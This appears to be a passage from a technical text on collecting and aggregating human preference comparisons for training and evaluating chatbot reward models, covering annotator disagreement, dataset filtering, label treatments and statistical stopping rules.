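A reward model learns from many similar pairs, and random reversals among them partly cancel. Jha's warning that anything using verdicts one at a time, such as a reward model, gets no protection from averaging therefore seems too strong. Consistent differences between groups of annotators don't cancel, and Jha found one in a test of three AI judges. All three agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could report that one of these judges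 agrees with people 54% of the time after hiring crowd workers, or 47% after hiring experts.

### Different tastes or ordinary mistakes?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement comes from people wanting different things. They found substantial disagreement in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes. The table lists the most common causes that appeared in both datasets, and a pair could have more than one.

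| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply used 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither reply is wrong, and sensible people could prefer either.

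But the researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the annotators. They also sampled only contested pairs. Replies often differ in length even when everyone agrees, so we would need the same figures for uncontested pairs to know whether a difference in length makes disagreement more likely. Two people with identical tastes who are each right 80% of the time will also disagree on 32% of pairs through mistakes alone, by the same arithmetic as for repeat agreement.

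Asking the same people again could separate the two explanations. Suppose five annotators split three to two over the necklace replies. If all five are wavering, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the short reply each time, they will all repeat their answers only about 4% of the time. If all five repeat their answers, and not just from memory, they probably have different preferences. MultiPref has no planned repeats, so its disagreements could be a mixture of both.

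### How NVIDIA removed disagreement

Some developers remove most of the disagreement before training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for a set of comparisons it released in October 2024. NVIDIA's vendor, Scale AI, assigned each task to three to five people, who scored the comparison from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote down their reasons. The scale had no zero because NVIDIA wanted people to look for small differences rather than stay neutral, but they could mark both replies as too bad to compare.

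A program then processed the scores:

1. Keep the three most similar scores and ignore the others.
2. Discard the task if those three are spread over more than two points. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the task goes. This removed 10% of tasks.
3. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the task out of training if the result is zero, as with −1, −1 and 1. This removed 22% of the remaining tasks.

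The final set had 7,118 pairs. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 at the end. The procedure would raise agreement even if the answers were meaningless, because when five people choose between two sides by flipping a coin, at least three always choose the same side. The raw figure is therefore the better guide to how much people agreed, although Wang and colleagues take the increase as a sign of reliable data.

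The filter also can't discard a task for the spread of its scores if five people gave valid ones, because at least three of them must favor the same reply, and scores on one side of the scale span at most two points. Suppose the necklace pair gets −2, −1 and −1 from people who prefer the short reply, and 1 and 2 from the others. The program keeps the three negative scores, averages them to −1.33 and records that the short reply is slightly better, so the training data doesn't distinguish this contested pair from one that everyone agreed on.

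The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 91.5 to 92.7 when NVIDIA used the strength scores to count a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. The written reasons did not raise scores, as models trained to write a justification before their verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for models trained to give only the verdict. The reasons could still help an investigator understand why people disagreed about a pair.

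NVIDIA's next collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was more than four times as large, with 40,476 samples from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The company added specialists: people with relevant degrees for science questions, software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. If even one annotator answered "neither response is valid", NVIDIA now removed the whole task, whereas the earlier paper describes excluding only that answer. The rest of the filter stayed much the same, except that NVIDIA published the tasks that averaged zero but still left them out of training.

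The new data contain another hint that results depend on who hires the annotators. Scale AI's annotators handled the general, science and coding tasks, and their combined scores clustered around −2 and 2. Annotators from another vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual tasks, and their scores clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between replies.

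Filtered data can be good for training. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) found that models improved steadily as they trained on more of HelpSteer3, while training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores left them worse than with no training. But the two sources differ in so many ways that we can't tell from this comparison how much the filter contributed.

### Screening the annotators

A developer can also reduce disagreement earlier, by choosing annotators who share its views. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, OpenAI tested applicants partly on how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off.

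Such a test screens out careful people with different tastes as well as careless people. Suppose an applicant likes short replies, the researchers like long ones, and this difference decides 30% of the test pairs. She can't score above 70%, however attentive she is. The annotators who pass will then agree with each other more often, partly because OpenAI selected them for agreeing with the same researchers.

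Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. According to Coyne, it chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. It banned only a small number who did very poor work.

Much less is known about what laboratories do now. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's. Laboratories usually buy comparisons from specialist vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and last six weeks. The buyer often discards more data from the early batches than from later ones, because both sides are still working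 out the instructions. Lambert adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows how they balance human and AI answers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the developers of leading chatbots handle pairs on which their annotators disagree.

### Five ways to treat a three-to-two split

The investigator can handle the five answers about the necklace replies in several ways. The table shows what a reward model would learn from each method if three people prefer the short reply.

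| Treatment | Lesson from this pair |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The short reply is better |
| Discarding | None |
| Soft label | 60% of people prefer the short reply |
| Weighting by reliability | Possibly that the long reply is better |
| Separate models | Short for some users, long for others |

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine annotators' labels, but it treats a three-to-two split like a unanimous vote. The Bradley-Terry training loss keeps falling as the chosen reply's score rises further above the other's, so training pushes the model towards ever greater confidence even when annotators were split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority verdicts scored one reply above the other by about as much on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

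Discarding the pair avoids that false confidence and makes sense if the annotators misunderstood the question. But if they have different tastes, the reward model gets no training data on questions where people differ, though it will still have to score replies to them during the chatbot's training.

A soft label records the proportion of votes. The loss for this pair becomes

−0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

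where P is the model's predicted chance that a person prefers the short reply. The loss is lowest at P = 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Entering the five answers as five separate records has the same effect. With only five people, the 60% is a very rough estimate of what the public prefers, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 88%.

Soft labels also can't distinguish a pair of nearly equal replies from a pair on which people have strong but opposite preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which people strongly disagreed, using a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A model trained on every MultiPref answer scored 0.438, slightly worse than one trained on majority verdicts, which scored 0.458. They then trained a model that predicts an average score and a spread for each reply,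 so that a divisive reply can have a middling average and a wide spread. It scored 0.615, which is better but still far from reliable, and it predicted individual choices as accurately as the majority model, at about 66%.

Weighting by reliability gives more influence to the answers of more reliable annotators. Suppose past answers suggest that the three who chose the short reply are each right 60% of the time, and the two who chose the long reply 80%. If the short reply is better, the chance of this exact split is 0.6³ × 0.2², or about 0.009. If the long reply is better, it is 0.4³ × 0.8², or about 0.041. With no other information, the long reply therefore has an 83% probability of being better, even though only a minority chose it.

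Statisticians often account for differences in annotator reliability by multiplying the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model by a number β for each annotator, as Liu and colleagues explain. At a gap of 1, someone with β = 2 picks the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time, and someone with β = 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time. Newer versions let β vary by subject, because a person may be reliable about code but not medicine. But all these versions assume that everyone shares the same underlying scores, so they penalize unusual tastes, much as a filter based on agreement with the majority does.

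The method also requires knowing who gave each answer. NVIDIA has since added HelpSteer2's individual answers to the public dataset, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes, but without identifying the annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats an answer's position in the record, such as first or second, as if it were a person. It reports that the positions have different scoring patterns and that weighting them improved training. But roughly 1,000 people worked on HelpSteer2, so each position probably mixes answers from many of them, and its weight is a poor measure of any one person's reliability.

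Training a separate reward model for each group of annotators avoids assuming that everyone shares the same scores. One model could learn from people who like short replies and another from people who like long ones. The investigator can't identify such groups from one pair, because any five people will disagree about something. Identifying them requires a pattern across many pairs, and most people label too few. In MultiPref, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found only 80 annotators with enough answers to set aside at least 50 answers for development and 10 for testing. The chatbot must also determine which group a new user belongs to, perhaps by asking.

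However the investigator handles disagreement, it helps to test contested pairs separately, because a single accuracy figure could hide that a method does well on easy pairs but ignores minority preferences on the others. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct doubtful preference labels, divides MultiPref into unanimous pairs, pairs with some disagreement, and pairs that annotators most often judged a tie. Prompts judged by ten or more people, like some in the Community Alignment dataset, allow a finer division.

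### Whose judgment should count?

The choice between these treatments also depends on what the annotators are for. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can be a source of evidence, telling the designers something they don't know about the facts or about what people prefer. Or they can be an authority, making decisions that the designers have agreed to respect.

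| Role | Whom to recruit | What to do with a three-to-two split |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Take the majority, or let the designers decide |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Take the majority, perhaps weighted by expertise |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample | Record 60% to 40% |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Follow a fair voting rule, often majority vote |

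The first and last rows can lead to the same verdict for different reasons. If the designers prefer the long necklace reply, they can overrule three annotators who were only supposed to extend the designers' judgment, but not a group they have given authority, because the group would then have no real authority.

For questions of fact, a narrow majority is weak evidence. If five people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time overall. But when they split three to two, two answers on each side cancel out and the majority is right only 70% of the time, no more often than one person alone. Looking up the answer or asking an expert may be more sensible in those cases.

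Coyne's distinction also affects how developers should check their data. High agreement is a good sign if annotators are tracking the designers' wishes or an objective fact, but it isn't needed if they represent a public that disagrees. So NVIDIA's filter fits the first two rows of the table fairly well, but it would be a poor way to find out how many people like long replies. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT is easier to defend, because OpenAI said openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Presenting the result as the public's view would have been misleading, because the screening selected people who agreed with the researchers.

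MultiPref's two groups raise the same issue, because neither can be assumed to give the correct labels for every kind of question. Experts are the natural choice for a question about chemistry, but a graduate degree doesn't particularly qualify someone to judge what most people find offensive. The crowd workers aren't a representative sample for that question either.

Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgments about different qualities separately. Annotators' judgments about a medication dose would count as evidence about facts, and their judgments about whether song lyrics are offensive would count as evidence about preferences. On whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, annotators would be treated as an authority. The company would mostly decide style, since the chatbot is its product. That is reasonable for a default style, but a chatbot can also adjust length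 for each user, so a company that wants to satisfy both groups in the necklace example has good reason to learn both preferences.

In practice the qualities are hard to separate. The 356-word reply is longer than the other but may also be more informative, and an annotator's overall choice combines the two. MultiPref partly addresses this by collecting separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall preference. Someone must still decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne leaves this open, and points out that the designers again face the same choice of deciding it themselves, seeking evidence or giving the decision to a representative group.

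## Deciding when to stop collecting comparisons

After deciding whose answers count, a developer has to decide how many to collect, which depends on the goal. To find the best of ten replies for one user, the developer can stop once no other reply is likely to be much better, even if the order of the other nine is unclear. To show that a new chatbot beats the old one, the developer needs enough votes to make chance an unlikely explanation for the result. To train a reward model, the developer keeps collecting until more comparisons no longer improve its predictions enough to justify their cost. The searches in earlier sections stopped at a chosen precision, after a fixed number of questions, or when the next question was no longer worth asking, and none of these rules suits all three goals.

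### Finding the best option for one person

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, propose a method called ALEC for choosing among a modest number of options. It uses comparisons from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The person says which of two options is better and also how many times better, up to nine. For n options, ALEC works as follows:

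1. Ask n comparisons that link all the options, directly or through others.
2. Give each option a weight, so that the ratios between weights match the answers as closely as possible, and rank the options.
3. Compare the leader with the highest-ranked option it hasn't yet faced. If it has faced them all, do the same for the option in second place.
4. Update the weights and the ranking after every answer, and continue until the stopping rule applies.

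One example uses published answers about the consumption of seven drinks. The starting answers suggest that people drink four times as much water as tea, because they rate water at twice coffee and coffee at twice tea. This estimate combines the errors of two answers. ALEC then selects the direct comparison of water with tea, where the answer is three times as much, and the estimate becomes 3.3. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek calculate the uncertainty by treating each answer as an electrical resistor with a resistance of 1. Two in a row have a resistance of 2, and adding a direct connection lowers it to 2/3, so the variance of the estimate falls by two thirds.

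The recommended stopping rule allows a small loss so that the search doesn't continue just to separate two nearly equal options. After each answer, the computer estimates the probability, for each rival, that the leader's weight is more than 5% below the rival's. It adds up these probabilities and stops if the total is at most 0.10. If the total stays above 0.10, it stops after 2n further questions and should report that it reached this limit, since the risk may still be too high.

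In the paper's version of the drinks example, which allows no loss and assumes fairly consistent answers, the search stops after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons. With the recommended settings, the same formula gives a risk of 0.15 after 9 comparisons and 0.097 after 10, so the search would stop after 10.

The table shows how the recommended rule performed with simulated people. An error factor of 1.35 means that a typical answer was too high or too low by about that factor.

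| Options | Error factor | Average further questions | Runs stopped by the risk estimate | Share of those with a loss above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.16 | 14.0 of 22 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 1.35 | 16.4 of 22 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 1.65 | 18.2 of 22 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 1.16 | 20.2 of 30 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1.35 | 23.7 of 30 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 1.65 | 26.6 of 30 | 28% | 9.5% |

The observed losses stayed within the promised 10% limit, although the 95% confidence interval for the last row reaches 13.5%. Whether this limit holds also depends on how much noise the investigator assumes. With the more optimistic assumption from the drinks example, the share rose to 17–18% in the noisiest settings.

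The rule asked 11% to 36% fewer further questions than always asking the maximum. A fairer baseline is a fixed number of questions at least as large as the rule's average. Compared with that baseline, the rule was significantly better at finding the best option in only one of the six settings. Its main benefit may be that users can see how far to trust the result.

The only human data in the paper are two published sets of answers, one about the drinks and one about 11 indicators of workplace safety. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek replayed them from 500 random starting points. After ten further questions about the safety indicators, ALEC's top-ranked indicator matched the one from the complete set of answers in 92.6% of runs, compared with 97.2% for an improved version of a rule from 1987. These tests did not use ALEC to question people live, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek name a study with people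 as the main next step. Such a study would need to repeat some questions, because ALEC asks about each pair only once and estimates noise from how consistent the answers are with each other.

### Why beating every rival may not be enough

A less demanding rule is to stop when the leader has won a direct comparison with every other option. In the simulations, that leader also won the complete set of comparisons in 82.7% to 96.1% of runs. But the answers were noisy, so even the complete sets identified the best option in only 67.5% to 91.4% of runs.

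An option that leads partway through can lose its place because the final weights depend on every answer. Suppose a person says that A is 1.1 times as good as B and 1.1 times as good as C, but that B is nine times as good as C. When every pair has been compared, an option's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of its ratios. For A this is the cube root of 1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.07. For B it is the cube root of 1/1.1 × 1 × 9, or 2.02, so B comes first even though the person preferred A to B. An investigator who stopped after A's two wins would miss this because they would not have asked about B and C.

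Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that a leader will stay first if its narrowest win exceeds a threshold, which rises with the number of options and with the inconsistency of the complete set. The investigator can't measure that inconsistency before all the answers are in, so she has to assume an upper limit. The threshold is also hard to meet. With 11 options, a leader that wins every comparison nine to one is certain to stay first only if the inconsistency index is below 0.131, whereas researchers usually accept values up to about 0.37. The proof covered at most 21.6% of the leaders that had beaten every rival, and at most 0.2% when there were 11 or more options. Because the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of answers, which rarely occurs, it can rarely guarantee that a leader that has beaten every rival will stay first, although such a leader usually does.

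### How many votes separate two models

When a developer compares two chatbots, the answers come from many people and the aim is to detect a difference in their win rates. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for the number of votes:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm (declaring a winner when the models are equally good), and z₂ depends on the desired chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5% risk and a 90% chance, z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 1.28, so n ≈ 2.63/δ².

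| True win rate | 5% false alarms, 80% detection | 5% false alarms, 90% detection | 1% false alarms, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,570 | 9,300 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 | 1,490 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 | 372 |

With 263 votes, a model must win about 56% of them for the result to be statistically significant. A model with a true win rate of 60% reaches that threshold nine times out of ten. A true rate of 52% is one-fifth as far from an even split, so detecting it as reliably takes 25 times as many votes.

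These figures exclude ties, which are common when models are close. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, the typical tie rate among close pairs was 21%. At that rate, collecting 6,570 decisive votes would take about 8,300 comparisons.

The data in Lee's paper don't support the abstract's claim that most comparisons between models have margins too small to detect with the usual number of votes. Of 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes, only six had win rates within ten percentage points of 50%. The median pair had a win rate of about 82%, which takes 26 votes to detect. In BigCodeArena, where people compare computer code and see it run, 27 of 66 pairs were within ten points of 50%. But some of those pairs had as few as ten votes, and with ten votes, two equal models would have an observed win rate more than ten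 points from 50% about a third of the time. Lee's warning about small margins is most relevant to a developer who compares a model with a slightly improved version of itself.

Lee also asks whether the investigator would need fewer votes if they chose prompts cleverly. They would not if the difference between the models is spread fairly evenly over many kinds of prompt. The safest plan is to sample each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. An investigator who neglects coding prompts, for example, could miss a difference that appears mainly in code.

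If a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference between two models, an investigator can find them with a short screening round and collect the remaining votes on those prompts. When Lee replayed existing votes this way, the average chance of detecting a difference rose from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, but did not improve on Chatbot Arena. Screening also changes what the votes measure. If they are concentrated on coding prompts, for example, they show which model is better at code rather than which one users prefer overall.

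Using many different prompts within each kind also helps. Suppose ten people judge the replies to each prompt, and the correlation between their votes is 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as with independent votes, so a comparison that needs 263 independent votes needs about 500 of these.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin. In the paper's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a full study of about 730 votes. But the 95% confidence interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. At 70% the study would need fewer than 70 votes, and at 50% no number would be enough. A pilot can identify a very large difference, but it can't distinguish 52% from 60%. It seems better to decide in advance on the smallest win rate worth detecting, say 55%, and collect enough votes to detect it.

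### Looking at the results too often

The formula assumes that the investigator tests the result once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. If she checks as the votes arrive and stops at the first significant result, two equal models have many chances to look different. *Bayes with No Shame*, a 2026 paper on statistical prediction, reports a simulation with a fair coin in which testing at the 5% significance level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses gave a false alarm in 16.5% of runs.

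Checking the results more often makes a false conclusion more likely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose between two profiles at random. Checking after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, produced a false alarm about 35% of the time. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models with 200 checks, and between 30% and 51% of runs contained at least one false statement about the ranking.

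An investigator who wants only a few checks can schedule them in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For five equally spaced checks, Pocock's 1977 rule sets each threshold at about 1.6%, which keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%.

A sequential test lets an investigator check the results after every vote. Khosravi and Huo explain their version with an imaginary gambler, an idea that also works for votes between two models. The gambler starts with $1 and bets 20% of his money on model A before each vote, so a win multiplies his money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the models are equally good, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits his chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. The investigator can therefore declare A better as soon as he reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of doing so when the models are equally good.

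To test in both directions, she adds a second gambler who backs B and stops when either reaches $40. If A's true win rate is 60%, A's gambler reaches $40 after about 190 votes on average, fewer than the 263 in the table, though an unlucky run takes much longer. If the true rate is 52%, staking 20% is too much for such a small edge, and A's gambler gradually loses his money. Khosravi and Huo therefore average over several gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. This is less efficient than knowing the best stake, but it works for a wide range of margins.

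The power-one test from the section on probabilistic bisection gives a similar guarantee and has the same drawback, which is that the sequential threshold is stricter than the ordinary one when an investigator tests a fixed set of data only once. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the sequential threshold left five of nine neighboring pairs of models on a benchmark unresolved, while an ordinary test left four. The savings in data come from easy comparisons, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes in its survey of ways to shorten evaluations. Comparing closely matched models may still take almost all the data.

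A developer also needs a way to stop when the models are practically equal. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) treats this as deciding whether the update made the model better, made it worse, or left it unchanged within a set tolerance. For ranking many models from people's votes, *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* proposes a sequential method called SERPANT. A public leaderboard can keep collecting votes indefinitely. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, gives each model a range of possible ranks and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

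### When more training data stops helping

Developers of reward models usually use a learning curve to decide when to stop collecting comparisons. They train the model on random portions of the comparisons, such as 10%, 20% and 40%, and test each version on the same held-out comparisons. If the score is still rising at the largest portion, more data of the same kind will probably help. A significance test isn't suited to this decision because the developers aren't trying to prove that one candidate beats another.

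*ResponseRank* reports such a curve for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. (The scores can't be shares of pairs predicted correctly, because guessing would then score 50%.)

| Share of training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33.2% |
| 20% | 37.7% |
| 40% | 43.4% |
| 60% | 48.6% |
| 70% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 52.7% |
| 100% | 52.6% |

The last two rows are weak evidence that the model has stopped improving, because going from 90% to 100% adds only a ninth to the data and each average is uncertain by about a point. Comparing scores each time the data doubles is a better test. The score rose by 4.5 points from 10% to 20%, by 5.7 from 20% to 40%, and by 8.2 from 40% to 80%, so there is no sign yet of diminishing returns per doubling. A developer who stopped at 70%, after a gain of only 0.4 points, would have missed another 3.6 points.

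A curve that really is flat shows only that more of the same data won't help. The reward model may be too small, or the candidates may be too alike for it to learn anything new, as with the uniformly secular replies that Zhang and colleagues studied. The developer should also check calibration and later behavior as well as accuracy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one reply a 70% chance, people choose that reply about 70% of the time. Later behavior matters because a chatbot can stop improving sooner than the reward model does. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot needed far fewer selected pairs than the reward model.

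### How noisy labels hide improvement

Noisy test labels cap the score of even a perfect reward model, as in the memory study. If each label matches the annotator's settled preference with probability 0.8, and a model is right about that preference on a share a of the pairs, its measured accuracy is

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

When a random 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right on 80% of pairs scores 68% against them, and one that is right on 90% scores 74%, so a real gain of ten points shows up as six. A perfect model would score 80%, so a curve that levels off there may mean the model has nothing left to learn from these annotators. With cleaner labels, the same score would leave much more room to improve. Planned repeat comparisons help the developer tell which is the case.

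The developer can also collect several labels for each test pair. If errors are independent, the majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, and a real gain of ten points then measures as 7.9 points. A larger test set also reduces random error. With 1,000 pairs, a score of 74% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Testing every version on the same pairs cancels part of this error, but a one-point gain could still be due to chance.

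Noise in the training labels limits a model less, because the model can average over many comparisons and become more accurate than any single label. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) added noise to simulated training comparisons but kept the test set clean. More noise made the trained models worse and their results more variable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons and used the Bradley-Terry model to add noise, which flipped 33.6% of them. Performance still followed the same trend as the models grew, but less closely. The paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

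Averaging can't help if the labels contain no information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of the training labels with random ones, and the average score on RewardBench fell gradually from 84.3% with the original labels to 53.2% when all were random. A bias that the annotators share, such as a taste for longer replies, doesn't average out either, and a learning curve based on the same annotators' labels will improve as the model learns that bias.

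### Checking the decision with fresh comparisons

Stopping as soon as a result looks good tends to exaggerate it. Suppose a model's true win rate is 55% and many investigators each collect 100 votes. A result is significant only if the model wins about 60 or more, which happens in roughly one study in six. In those studies, the observed win rate averages about 62%. If those investigators then collected new votes, the win rate in the new votes would average 55%.

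A fresh sample of comparisons is the most direct check on a decision to stop. The investigator should fix its size in advance and use only the new votes to estimate the win rate. For a reward model, the fresh comparisons should come from new prompts, because the developer may have used the old test set many times to choose between versions. If one person makes all the comparisons, the investigator can show them the chosen option again beside its closest rivals, with the sides swapped. For personal preferences, which have no true value to check against, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek suggest testing whether the result agrees with a complete set of comparisons or with direct ratings.

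### What split-half reliability measures

Another check, which needs no new data, is to split the existing comparisons in two and see how closely the results match. *LLMAdBench* did this for people's preferences about where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's reply. The advertisement could come before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. For each of 258 conversations, annotators compared all six pairs of positions, once with the advertisement labeled as sponsored and once without the label.

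The researchers randomly divided the conversations into two halves, used each half to estimate a score for every position, and calculated the correlation ρ between the two sets of four scores. Since each half contains only half the data, they then applied the Spearman-Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of the full dataset:

reliability = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

Over 100 random splits, the reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. The first figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 between halves. These results are good evidence that the dataset is large enough to estimate the four average scores for these annotators. More comparisons from them would probably change the scores little.

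These split-half reliabilities could be high even if individual answers were unreliable. Each half contains 774 comparisons, and every position appears in 387 of them, so most of the random variation averages out. Suppose the four positions win 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% of their comparisons, and nobody chooses a tie. The random error in each percentage is then about 2.5 points, which is small compared with the differences between positions, and the corrected reliability is about 0.975. But under the Bradley-Terry model, two independent answers to the same question would agree only about 53% of the time, and someone who knew the four scores exactly would correctly predict only 62% of individual answers.

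The real data don't show how often two annotators would agree, because *LLMAdBench* keeps only one label for each question. A language model trained on some of the labels matched 50.5% of the held-out labels when the advertisement was marked as sponsored and 55.8% when it wasn't. Those figures cover all six questions annotators answered about each pair, each with three possible answers. Some of the mismatches are presumably the model's mistakes.

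The split also can't detect a bias that all the annotators share. *LLMAdBench* had only 12 annotators, all students or researchers at universities, and it split the conversations, not the annotators, so the same person's answers could appear in both halves. If the 12 disliked opening advertisements more than most people do, the scores from both halves would reflect that dislike and still agree. Putting different annotators in each half would test whether the scores depend on a few individuals, but testing whether they apply to people outside this group would require new annotators.
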